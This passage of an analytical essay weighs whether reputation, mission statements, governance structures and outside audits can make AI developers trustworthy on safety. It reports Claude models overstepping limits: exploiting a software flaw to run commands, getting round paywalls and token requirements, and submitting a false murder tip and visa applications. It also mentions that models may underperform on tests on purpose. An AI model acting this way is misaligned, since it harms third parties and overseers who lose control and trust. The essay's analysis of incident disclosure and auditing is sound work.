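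They had enough data to do this for 384 of the companies, whose shares lost $152.5 billion in all. Correcting the false figures accounted for $37.4 billion of this, and fines and class-action settlements for another $13.6 billion. The remaining $101.5 billion, about 7.5 times the legal penalties, was the loss from damaged reputations. For every dollar by which companies had inflated their value, they lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

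A remainder like this includes any loss the researchers did not subtract. Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge that theirs includes the managers' time spent on the investigation and the cost of new internal controls, which are real losses but not quite what most people mean by reputation. But about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the estimate also misses some of what their shareholders lost. The exact multiple may be wrong, but only a very large error would make the legal penalties the main punishment.

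Companies that break environmental law suffer much smaller reputational losses. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that these companies' shares fell only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, with no sign of a further loss from customers or suppliers turning away. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and on more recent cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty. Legal penalties had grown in the meantime, but by less than the companies' value, so the one punishment that had an effect had become weaker.

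The usual explanation is that the people harmed by a polluter don't do business with it. Someone who lives downstream of a factory may never have bought anything from it, and its customers get the same goods whether or not the river is clean. False accounts, by contrast, deceive investors and lenders whose money the company will need again. The same pattern holds in most of the other cases where economists have found large reputational losses. False advertising, product recalls, air disasters and fraud against the defence department all hurt people who were paying the company.

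A more recent study, *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026), found that companies' shares fall by 1% to 1.5% around a data breach, and by a similar amount around 2,700 other damaging events across a wide range of environmental, social and governance problems. Some of those events presumably hurt outsiders, so investors do seem to react to harm of that kind. But the study measured the whole fall in the share price, including any part caused by expected fines, so it doesn't contradict the environmental studies.

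For a company worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic briefly was, a 1% fall in value is $20 billion, which would pay for a great deal of testing. Even if poor testing had only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the expected loss would be $2 billion. AI companies might not lose 1% over poor testing, though, because a hacked company has usually exposed somebody's records, while a company that skipped a test may not have hurt anyone yet.

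After the breaches, the companies improved their computer security and gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years. They also raised wages by up to $1,200 per worker, but only when the breach had exposed employees' records. Akey and colleagues regard this as rational, because companies are trying to win back the people whose good opinion they have lost. It is less reassuring for people whose opinion the company doesn't need, and giving to charity does nothing to make the records safer.

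### Customers and strangers

Reputation should protect an AI company's customers much better than it protects strangers. If a model invents a drug allergy in a patient's notes, the hospital suffers directly, has a good chance of noticing, and will probably tell other hospitals. A developer that sells to hospitals therefore has good reason to prevent such mistakes.

Suppose a hospital uses a model for its notes, and somebody else uses the same model to attack a distant town's water supply. The developer is then in roughly the position of a polluter, because the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. The hospital may disapprove, but its notes are as good as before. Switching suppliers would take money and staff time, and the people in the town would not reimburse it.

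The hospital has little incentive to switch to a more careful developer to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would harm it too. Its choice would hardly change the risk, and it would pay the whole cost of switching while most of the benefit went to others. Punishing a developer after a catastrophe would also be too late to prevent the harm, and a company can't lose more than all its business, however many people are hurt.

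Reputation may give AI companies some reason to prevent harm to people other than their customers, because some failures that annoy customers are also signs of worse to come. For example, if a model took computing power without permission to run tasks of its own, any business would object to the cost, and a safety researcher would object for more serious reasons. Customers who punished the developer for this would also protect strangers, without meaning to. But a model that helps a novice make a pathogen may still do everything its other customers ask, which would give them little reason to complain.

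The repeated game gives a sense of how much difference this makes. Let V now be the developer's yearly profit from all its customers, keep it at 10 units, and let s be the share of that business that leaves when a skipped safeguard becomes public. The condition for keeping the safeguard is now

g ≤ psδV/(1 − δ).

If only a tenth of the business leaves, and the chance of discovery is still one in ten, the patient developer's limit falls from 9 to 0.9 and the impatient developer's from 1 to 0.1. Better detection could make up the difference only if discovery were certain, which would bring the patient developer's limit back to 9.

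Competition makes the problem worse. Customers leave over a slow release whether or not they care about strangers, so the share that a careful developer loses to faster rivals, q, stays as it was. The condition becomes

g ≤ (ps − q)F,

where F is the value of the future business, 90 for the patient developer. With p and s both at 0.1, the limit reaches zero when q is just 1%. If careful testing would lose the developer more than one customer in a hundred, it does better commercially by skipping the test, even if the test itself is free.

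Nobody knows the value of s for AI companies. A tenth is only an illustration, and the environmental studies would be consistent with a value close to zero. Some buyers might leave over harm to strangers because they fear embarrassment, or because they are public bodies that answer to the people harmed. A developer that sells mostly to such buyers would lose more business from such harm.

### Safety ratings

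Buyers who do care need a way to tell developers apart. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the experts public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026.

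In the Future of Life Institute's summary table, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers preparation for the most extreme risks. The reviewers objected that the leading companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause development.

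A rating like this could help reputation work, because it condenses documents that few purchasing managers would read into a letter grade. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) brought the results to a business audience, with the warning that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A hospital could fairly conclude from the index that Anthropic publishes more about its safety work than Mistral does, but not that Anthropic's model makes fewer mistakes in patients' notes.

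A more basic limit of the index is that the reviewers graded what companies had published or were willing to tell them, and did not run the companies' tests or inspect their records. They may well give the same grade to a developer that tested for two months and one that tested for a weekend. The panel also used its discretion in weighting the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

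There is little sign so far that safety grades affect sales. OpenAI's overall grade slipped from C+ to C in July, but its revenue grew strongly in the third quarter. One quarter is weak evidence, but if many business customers were choosing suppliers by safety grade, at least some of them would probably say so.

### Public distrust

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used different questions to measure Americans' views on AI, and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

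Few Americans are confident that technology company leaders will act in the public's best interests, according to another Pew survey reported by Ludwig (2026) in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*. Johnson (2026) writes in an opinion article, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, that most voters do not trust the heads of AI companies to make decisions in society's interest. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), published in August, reports that people trust the makers even less than the technology.

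Even distrust this widespread disciplines a company only if people think worse of it than of its rivals. If they distrust all the companies equally, they have no reason to switch from one to another, and a company that behaves better than the rest gets little credit for it. Pollsters mostly ask about the industry as a whole, which doesn't show whether people distrust some companies more than others. The question in YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), for example, covers the leaders of all the major AI companies at once.

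Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the public's attitude toward AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, with causes that go back decades, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. He doubts that marketing will help but thinks that delivering the promised benefits, such as cures for cancer, would. Amodei has an interest in this diagnosis, since he was replying to people who blame the public mood on his own warnings about AI. If he is right, though, a single company can't do much to improve its reputation with the public by testing its models carefully.

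### Did customers leave after known failures?

People often keep using AI systems that they know to be unreliable. The share of Americans who get news from chatbots has risen since 2025, although 57% of those who do so say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). These users may check what they read, or find the chatbots useful enough to put up with the errors.

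Safety failures seem to have had no more effect. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own that summer, and six more cases of worrying behaviour in September. At the beginning of October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. These figures show little sign of a public backlash, though some of the improvement may be chance and the pollsters asked about AI in general.

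Anthropic's growth slowed in the second half of the year, but the revenue figures don't show whether any customers who left did so because of the July incidents or because a model disappointed them.

Nobody has published a study of AI companies like the ones on false financial accounts and pollution, and until recently it would have been very hard to do one. The method measures whether a company's share price falls on the day the news breaks. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until 19 November 2026, and OpenAI still has none. Google's parent company does, but their price depends on advertising and much else besides AI. Developers also don't publish their customers' reasons for leaving, so a hospital group could have cancelled a large contract over poor testing without outsiders knowing. The evidence that customers ignore safety failures is therefore quite thin, and is mostly that nobody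 has noticed them reacting.

### Does candour pay?

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from the companies themselves. This gives companies a reason not to look hard for their own mistakes or publish them, because a company that does both may end up with a worse reputation than one that does neither.

Anthropic took this risk on 9 October 2026 when it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes several things its Claude models had done without authorisation. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it got round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the incidents it had reported in the summer.

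One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in the form as though it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam.

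Officials responded harshly. The police called the incident "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a State Department official revealed another case, in which a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, none of which the department had processed. The White House's AI task force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems.

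Suppose a developer loses 1 unit of reputation if it publishes an incident, and 10 if it hides the incident and the truth comes out. Publishing is then better for its reputation only if the chance of exposure is more than 10%. The chance was probably much lower for a false tip in a police spam folder. A developer concerned only with its reputation would have kept quiet, and it would have been even better off not looking for such cases.

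Yet Anthropic did publish, saying it believes it is important to be open about what its models do. It may also have expected some benefit. It was about to sell shares to the public, which is a bad time to hide things from regulators. Openness also earns some credit with the people who rate AI companies. Information sharing has more indicators than any other area of the Future of Life Institute's index, and Anthropic got its best grade there, a B+. The disclosure can't have done much financial damage, because six weeks later investors bought a record amount of the company's shares.

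Some of the criticism was also about delay, which a company can avoid by publishing sooner. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to the task force, but the visa applications dated from May and August and the false tip from July. The task force warned all developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Anthropic was also not completely open. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and the details about the visa applications came from the government. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a good fix because it addresses the cause.

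A hospital comparing AI developers would do better to ask each one how it searches for incidents, how soon it tells the people affected, and what it changed afterwards than to count reported incidents. Counting could easily mislead the hospital, because Anthropic and OpenAI will look worse than a developer that has never published an incident. A developer that reports none should have to explain how thoroughly it searched.

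Governments can reduce the harm a company suffers from reporting an incident by requiring all companies to report, since each one then stands out less. The task force tried to do this on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, when it told all AI companies that they must report incidents immediately and put right any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over them. But a company that hides its incidents gains even more when its honest rivals have to publish theirs, so the rule depends on somebody catching the companies that stay silent. Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the rule or what the penalties would be.

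## Can shared goals or a stated mission justify trust?

In the models so far, a developer keeps a safeguard only when skipping it would cost too much money. But its leaders may also want what the hospital wants, for reasons of their own. If they would be horrified if their AI system helped someone make a pathogen, they have a reason to test for that ability even if no customer asks.

Write h for the harm that other people can expect if the developer skips a safeguard, in the same units as its profits, and w for the weight it gives their losses compared with its own. It now keeps the safeguard when

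g ≤ pF + wh,

where g is again the gain from skipping it, p the chance that customers find out and leave, and F the value of their future business. With F at 90 and p at 0.01, the limit on g used to be 0.9. Suppose the expected harm to strangers is 100 and the developer counts it at a twentieth of its own losses. The limit rises to 5.9, enough to protect a safeguard that costs 5.

The extra term contains neither p nor F, so it stays at 5 even if nobody can discover the skipped test, or if the company is about to gain so much from one model that losing its customers no longer matters. It also includes the woman in the distant town, whom the earlier conditions left out. But the hospital can't observe w, and a developer that cares nothing for strangers behaves like a caring one whenever safety is profitable.

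To trust a developer on this ground, the hospital has to accept four premises:

1. The developer's leaders want what the public wants.
2. They control the company.
3. They will go on wanting it under pressure.
4. They judge well how to get it.

If the hospital is 80% confident of each, and they are independent, it should be only 41% confident of all four. To reach the 90% it needed in the earlier bet, it would have to be about 97% confident of each.

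### What do the leaders want?

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Hardly anyone would object to that, but people who accept it disagree about what follows from it. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thinks the company has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary harm from today's chatbots. The French developer Mistral, which releases models for anyone to modify, defended that practice in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) by saying that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe. So a developer could be sincere about its mission and still care less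 than the hospital does about errors in patients' notes.

A mission statement doesn't show sincerity either, because it costs almost nothing to write. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Suppose two developers each consider pledging to delay any model whose safeguards aren't ready. If people believe the pledge, the developer gains 20 from extra sales and easier recruitment. A delay costs 30 in lost sales. One developer cares about safety and values the harm avoided by a delay at 35, while the other cares only about money. If there is no penalty for breaking the pledge, both will make it, so the hospital can't use it to tell which developer cares about safety.

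Now suppose a developer that pledges has to put up a bond of 40, which it loses if it releases the model anyway. The uncaring developer would lose 10 by keeping the pledge (20 − 30) or 20 by breaking it (20 − 40), so it doesn't pledge. The caring developer gains 25 by pledging (20 − 30 + 35), and would have delayed the model even without a pledge. Only the caring developer pledges, which makes the pledge a costly signal.

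This works only if the delay is likely to be needed. If there is only an even chance that the safeguards will be late, the uncaring developer expects to gain 5 from pledging (20 − 15), so both developers pledge again. The uncaring one would still keep its word, but out of fear of losing the bond. And if a developer can withdraw the pledge before it applies, losing only 5 in embarrassment, the uncaring one gains 15 by pledging now and withdrawing later. The hospital therefore learns very little when a company makes a promise about a distant danger and can rewrite it later, and learns more when keeping the promise becomes expensive.

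Public warnings about AI are somewhere between talk and a costly signal. The history doesn't fit very well with the cynical view that companies warn of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. People feared dangerous AI before any of these companies existed, and companies such as Meta and Mistral could advertise the same way but mostly don't. The warnings may even have lost Anthropic some public goodwill. Still, a company can warn about a technology and go on building it, so a warning doesn't show how much business the company would give up for safety. Anthropic also seems to have been more reserved with investors. Mowshowitz found that its S-1 filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, and thought the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

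Each of the seven founders has made a more expensive pledge, to give away 80% of their stake (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so each pledge is worth about $16 billion. People who mainly wanted to be rich would be unlikely to make it. But it is weaker evidence that the founders will be careful, because a special share lets them keep control even if they give away 98% of their stock. A founder who wanted power, or wanted to win the race, could afford to give away the money. And a founder who plans to donate billions has as much reason as any investor to want a high share price.

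Anthropic gave a better signal in February 2026, when it refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal won Anthropic some admirers, but a company that cared only about money would probably have agreed.

### Who controls the company?

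Good intentions help the hospital only if the people who have them can act on them. Anthropic and OpenAI must balance profit against other interests because both are public benefit corporations. Their directors have wide freedom in how they do this, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting it wrong, so the woman in the distant town cannot. A company can also give up the status quite easily, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024 without announcing it.

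Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust chose one of five directors at first and three later. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust now elects four of seven directors, and the trustees choose their own successors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Their power is to replace directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive.

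The founders elect the other three directors with their special share, which also gives them their narrow majority of the general vote. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, it votes the same way as the public's shares. It disappears once fewer than three founders remain in the group that holds it. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no vote on general matters. So ordinary shareholders can't easily force the company to put profit first, although suppliers have contractual rights that give them some power over its financing. Zinner adds that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

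It is less clear whether the trustees could overrule the founders. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently override or even abolish the trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no power to override it in the company's certificate of incorporation, but noted that the trust agreement was still secret. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have a special class of stock for such disputes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) said it gives them tie-breaker votes on some issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when much of the staff agrees with it.

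The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair. The trustees could probably recognise fraud or obvious recklessness, but they would need others to tell them if a test for dangerous abilities was too easy.

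OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced terms under which the foundation alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, and a foundation committee can halt a model's release. However, the boards of the foundation and the business had nearly the same members at the time. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the business, so unlike Anthropic's trust, it has a financial interest in growth.

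Legal power may not be enough, though. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it could not keep him out. Google DeepMind has no comparable body. Its founders negotiated for years for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. Its chief executive may sincerely worry about AI, but he works for Google's parent company.

These structures can't satisfy everyone. The special share stops investors from pushing Anthropic's founders aside. The hospital should welcome that if it trusts the founders, but it has reason for concern if it wants protection in case they change.

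### What happened to the pause pledge?

A company's goals are clearest when an old promise conflicts with its business. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the policy as a commitment to pause development and release if the company couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

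The pledge did have some effect. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these filters on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that does not commit it to pausing if its rivals continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

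Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before it finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need looked impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

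A board member explained the change as a refusal to tie the company "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The comparison rather helps the critics, because Ulysses knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them in advance to ignore his orders.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation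 it is in. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its website.

The company had loosened the policy before. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its next level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders, and it activated safeguards at that level the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters. These arguments may well be right, but the timing is suspicious because the company dropped the requirement just before it had to meet it.

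### Promises at other companies

Other developers have done much the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Some military work may be defensible. But four companies with different missions and legal structures moved in the same direction within about two years, which suggests that competition and government demand influenced them more than their charters did.

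In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control future, more capable AI. It dissolved the team within a year, and former staff told reporters that the team never got its share. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax some of its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it promised to say so publicly. Google signed an international set of safety commitments in 2024, and the next year released a leading model weeks before publishing the document that described the model's safety tests.

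Anthropic's record looks worse than it should beside these because Anthropic promised more, and a company that never promised to pause can't break that promise. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen them again. Anthropic once hoped its policy would start a race to the top. If other companies were willing to copy its pledge, they may also drop theirs for the same reasons.

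### The case against Anthropic

Before these changes, Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, argued that Anthropic could not be trusted unless its governance changed. According to the summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, he considers the board and the trust weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and thinks fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal rules do. He also reports that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after public criticism of OpenAI for the same practice. Citing former employees, he accuses a co-founder of lying about the clauses.

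The clauses are probably the most damaging part of Samin's case, because they stop the people who know most from telling outsiders what they saw. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to use such clauses to prevent staff from raising safety concerns. The trust has also gained a majority of the board, but the founders now have their special share, so it's debatable whether the governance has changed as Samin wanted.

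Defenders of AI companies reply that leaders should change their minds as they learn, and that no company in a race can meet the critics' standard. Both points have some merit. But if competition excuses a developer from keeping its promises, the hospital shouldn't rely on them while the developer has competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifices, but thinks it can be the best of the available developers and still not be good enough.

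The most prominent attack was *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger, using its safety branding to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that safety researchers signed alongside people who want AI built as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

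The number of signatures doesn't show that the charges are true, and some signatories have AI companies of their own. The charge about pledges is mostly right. The word "quietly" doesn't fairly describe the February change, which Anthropic explained in a long public post, but it fits the 2025 change to its security rules better. On regulation, Mowshowitz thought a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted it was clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

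People can race to build something they think is dangerous without being hypocrites. If Anthropic's leaders believe that others will build self-improving AI anyway, they may sincerely think it safer to get there first. They would then expect a delay to cause more harm than it prevents, which makes h negative in the formula. In that case, the more they care about strangers, the more readily they will skip the safeguard. Constantin quotes a statement by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, that the signatories agree on little else but all see how dangerous it is for a company to convince itself that everyone would be better off if it won.

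This is why the fourth premise, good judgement, is the hardest to accept. Each leading developer can tell itself that the others are worse, and they can't all be right. Someone who already wants to win for other reasons will also find this argument easy to believe. Even if the hospital had complete proof of the leaders' good intentions, it wouldn't know whether they had made this mistake.

### When is a changed promise a broken one?

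Companies should sometimes change their safety policies. If a test turns out not to measure what its designers thought, a company shouldn't keep running it just because it promised to in 2023. Anthropic also said from the start that its policy would change, and it announced the February version openly. Even so, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

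Whether a change to a commitment is fair depends a good deal on whether it responds to new facts. Anthropic could not easily have known in 2023 how ambiguous its biology tests would be, so that ambiguity is a good reason to revise its commitments. Competition is a much worse reason. Askell and colleagues had already described the race to the bottom in 2019, and the promise to pause was valuable only because rivals might not pause. A promise to be careful "unless it puts us behind" would have reassured far fewer people. Anyone who joined Anthropic, or defended it, because of the stronger promise has a fair complaint.

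It also matters whether the company replaces the commitments it drops. Anthropic now promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them. These may prove useful, but they mostly require the company to describe the danger rather than stop, as the old pledge did. On balance, February's change was a fair revision of the tests but a breach of the promise to pause, though giving notice before a pause was required was much better than ignoring the promise afterwards.

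The hospital should therefore read the rules for changing a pledge before the pledge itself. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and one other senior employee propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, but can wait until the day it takes effect.

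## What can outsiders verify about a developer's claims?

Usually only the developer knows whether it is keeping its public pledges, so outside verification can change its incentives a great deal. In the repeated game, when customers had a 1% chance of discovering a skipped test, the patient developer would skip it for any gain above 0.9. If auditors had a 50% chance of discovering it and published what they found, that limit would rise to 45 if every customer then left, or to 4.5 if only a tenth of them did.

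Much of the current work on verifying developers' claims began with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. AI companies had published many statements of principle, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report recommended that developers make claims specific enough for evidence to count against them, and it proposed ten ways to supply that evidence. These included institutional measures, such as outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws, and technical ones, such as keeping a detailed record of how a developer built a system or measuring precisely how much computing a project used.

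### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the hospital's supplier says that its model refuses to help anyone make a pathogen, that experts spent two months testing it, that the safety team can stop a release, and that the model on sale is the one the experts tested. No single kind of evidence would settle all four claims.

The model's behaviour, including whether it refuses a request, is the easiest thing to check because an auditor can repeat the test. If the model refuses all of 3,000 requests drawn at random from a large set, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than one in a thousand of the whole set. But real attackers reword a request until something works, so the auditor has to do that too. To find out what the model could do for an attacker who succeeds, the auditor also needs a version with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply.

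A developer's claim that experts tested its system for two months is a claim about a process, and repeating the tests wouldn't show that the company ever ran them. The auditor needs the test plan, dated transcripts of the sessions, any results the company left out of its summary, and a chance to question the testers. The auditor can check a random sample of sessions instead of reading everything. If the company invented one session in ten, and the auditor can recognise an invented session, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one invented session.

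A written policy is poor evidence that the safety team can stop a release, because everyone at the company may know that the practice is different. The auditor would want to find out what happened the last time the safety team objected, by reading minutes and messages and talking to staff in private. It should also talk to former staff. Non-disparagement clauses like the ones Samin complained about are so damaging because they can discourage these people from speaking openly.

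Finally, some claims are about what a company's computers ran. To show that the model on sale is the one the experts tested, the company can compute a short fingerprint from the file that holds each model. Changing a single number in a file changes its fingerprint, so an auditor can compare the fingerprints without reading either file. To check claims about how much computing a company used, an auditor needs records from the data centres, preferably backed by bills from the cloud suppliers. With such records, an auditor could probably have settled whether OpenAI kept its promise of computing for its safety team.

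### Auditing the hospital's claim

A company's statement that it "tested the model before release for dangerous abilities" is too vague to audit, because a weekend of careless testing would make it true. The auditor and the company first have to replace it with a claim specific enough for evidence to disprove. For example, the company might claim that between March and May, twelve biologists spent at least 600 hours trying to get this version of the model, with its safeguards off, to help with a list of steps in making a pathogen. It might also claim that none of them got more help than a textbook would have given.

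The auditor then needs a standard for what counts as enough testing. No standard is generally accepted, so the auditor might have to compare the company's tests with what other developers do. It should not just adopt the company's measure, since the company may have picked an easy one. The two sides also have to agree on what the auditor may see and publish. They should do this in writing before anyone knows the result, because the company will bargain much harder if the result is bad.

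Once the terms are settled, the auditor checks that the fingerprint of the tested model matches that of the model on sale, picks transcripts at random and questions some of the biologists. It also repeats some of the tests and tries attacks of its own. If one of these attacks gets the model to give dangerous help that the company's experts missed, the company may have described its process accurately but still tested badly, and the auditor should report those as two separate findings.

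Next, the company sees a draft and can correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. In the published finding, the auditor should tell the hospital which version the finding covers, what they could not see, how confident they are, and when the finding lapses. If the company updates the model a week later, the hospital may be using a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

### A proposal for frontier audits

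Audits like this are rare. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose making them normal for companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would check the company's own claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do harm inside a company before any customer uses it.

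Brundage and colleagues argue that the simpler approach of making companies publish everything and letting outsiders judge cannot work on its own. Some details should stay secret, because a full account of how a model could help somebody make a weapon would be useful to people who want one, and a full account of the safeguards would help people get round them. Most readers also couldn't interpret the details. The hospital's purchasing office would not know whether a given score on a biology test was worrying. And a company that chooses what to publish can leave out the conditions of a test or soften a bad result, so outsiders would still be relying on the company's assessment of itself.

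Secrecy will probably matter more as AI improves. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally or sell them only to selected customers, so tests of public products will reveal less. Models may also become able to do badly on a test on purpose.

Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Audits could also reduce the market-for-lemons problem, since a careful developer could show hospitals evidence that a careless one couldn't copy. But an audit costs money and takes time, and if only careful developers pay for one, they may fall further behind careless competitors.

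Because audits vary in depth, the proposal sorts them into four "AI Assurance Levels". At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word, examines more of the company, and can rule out worse kinds of error.

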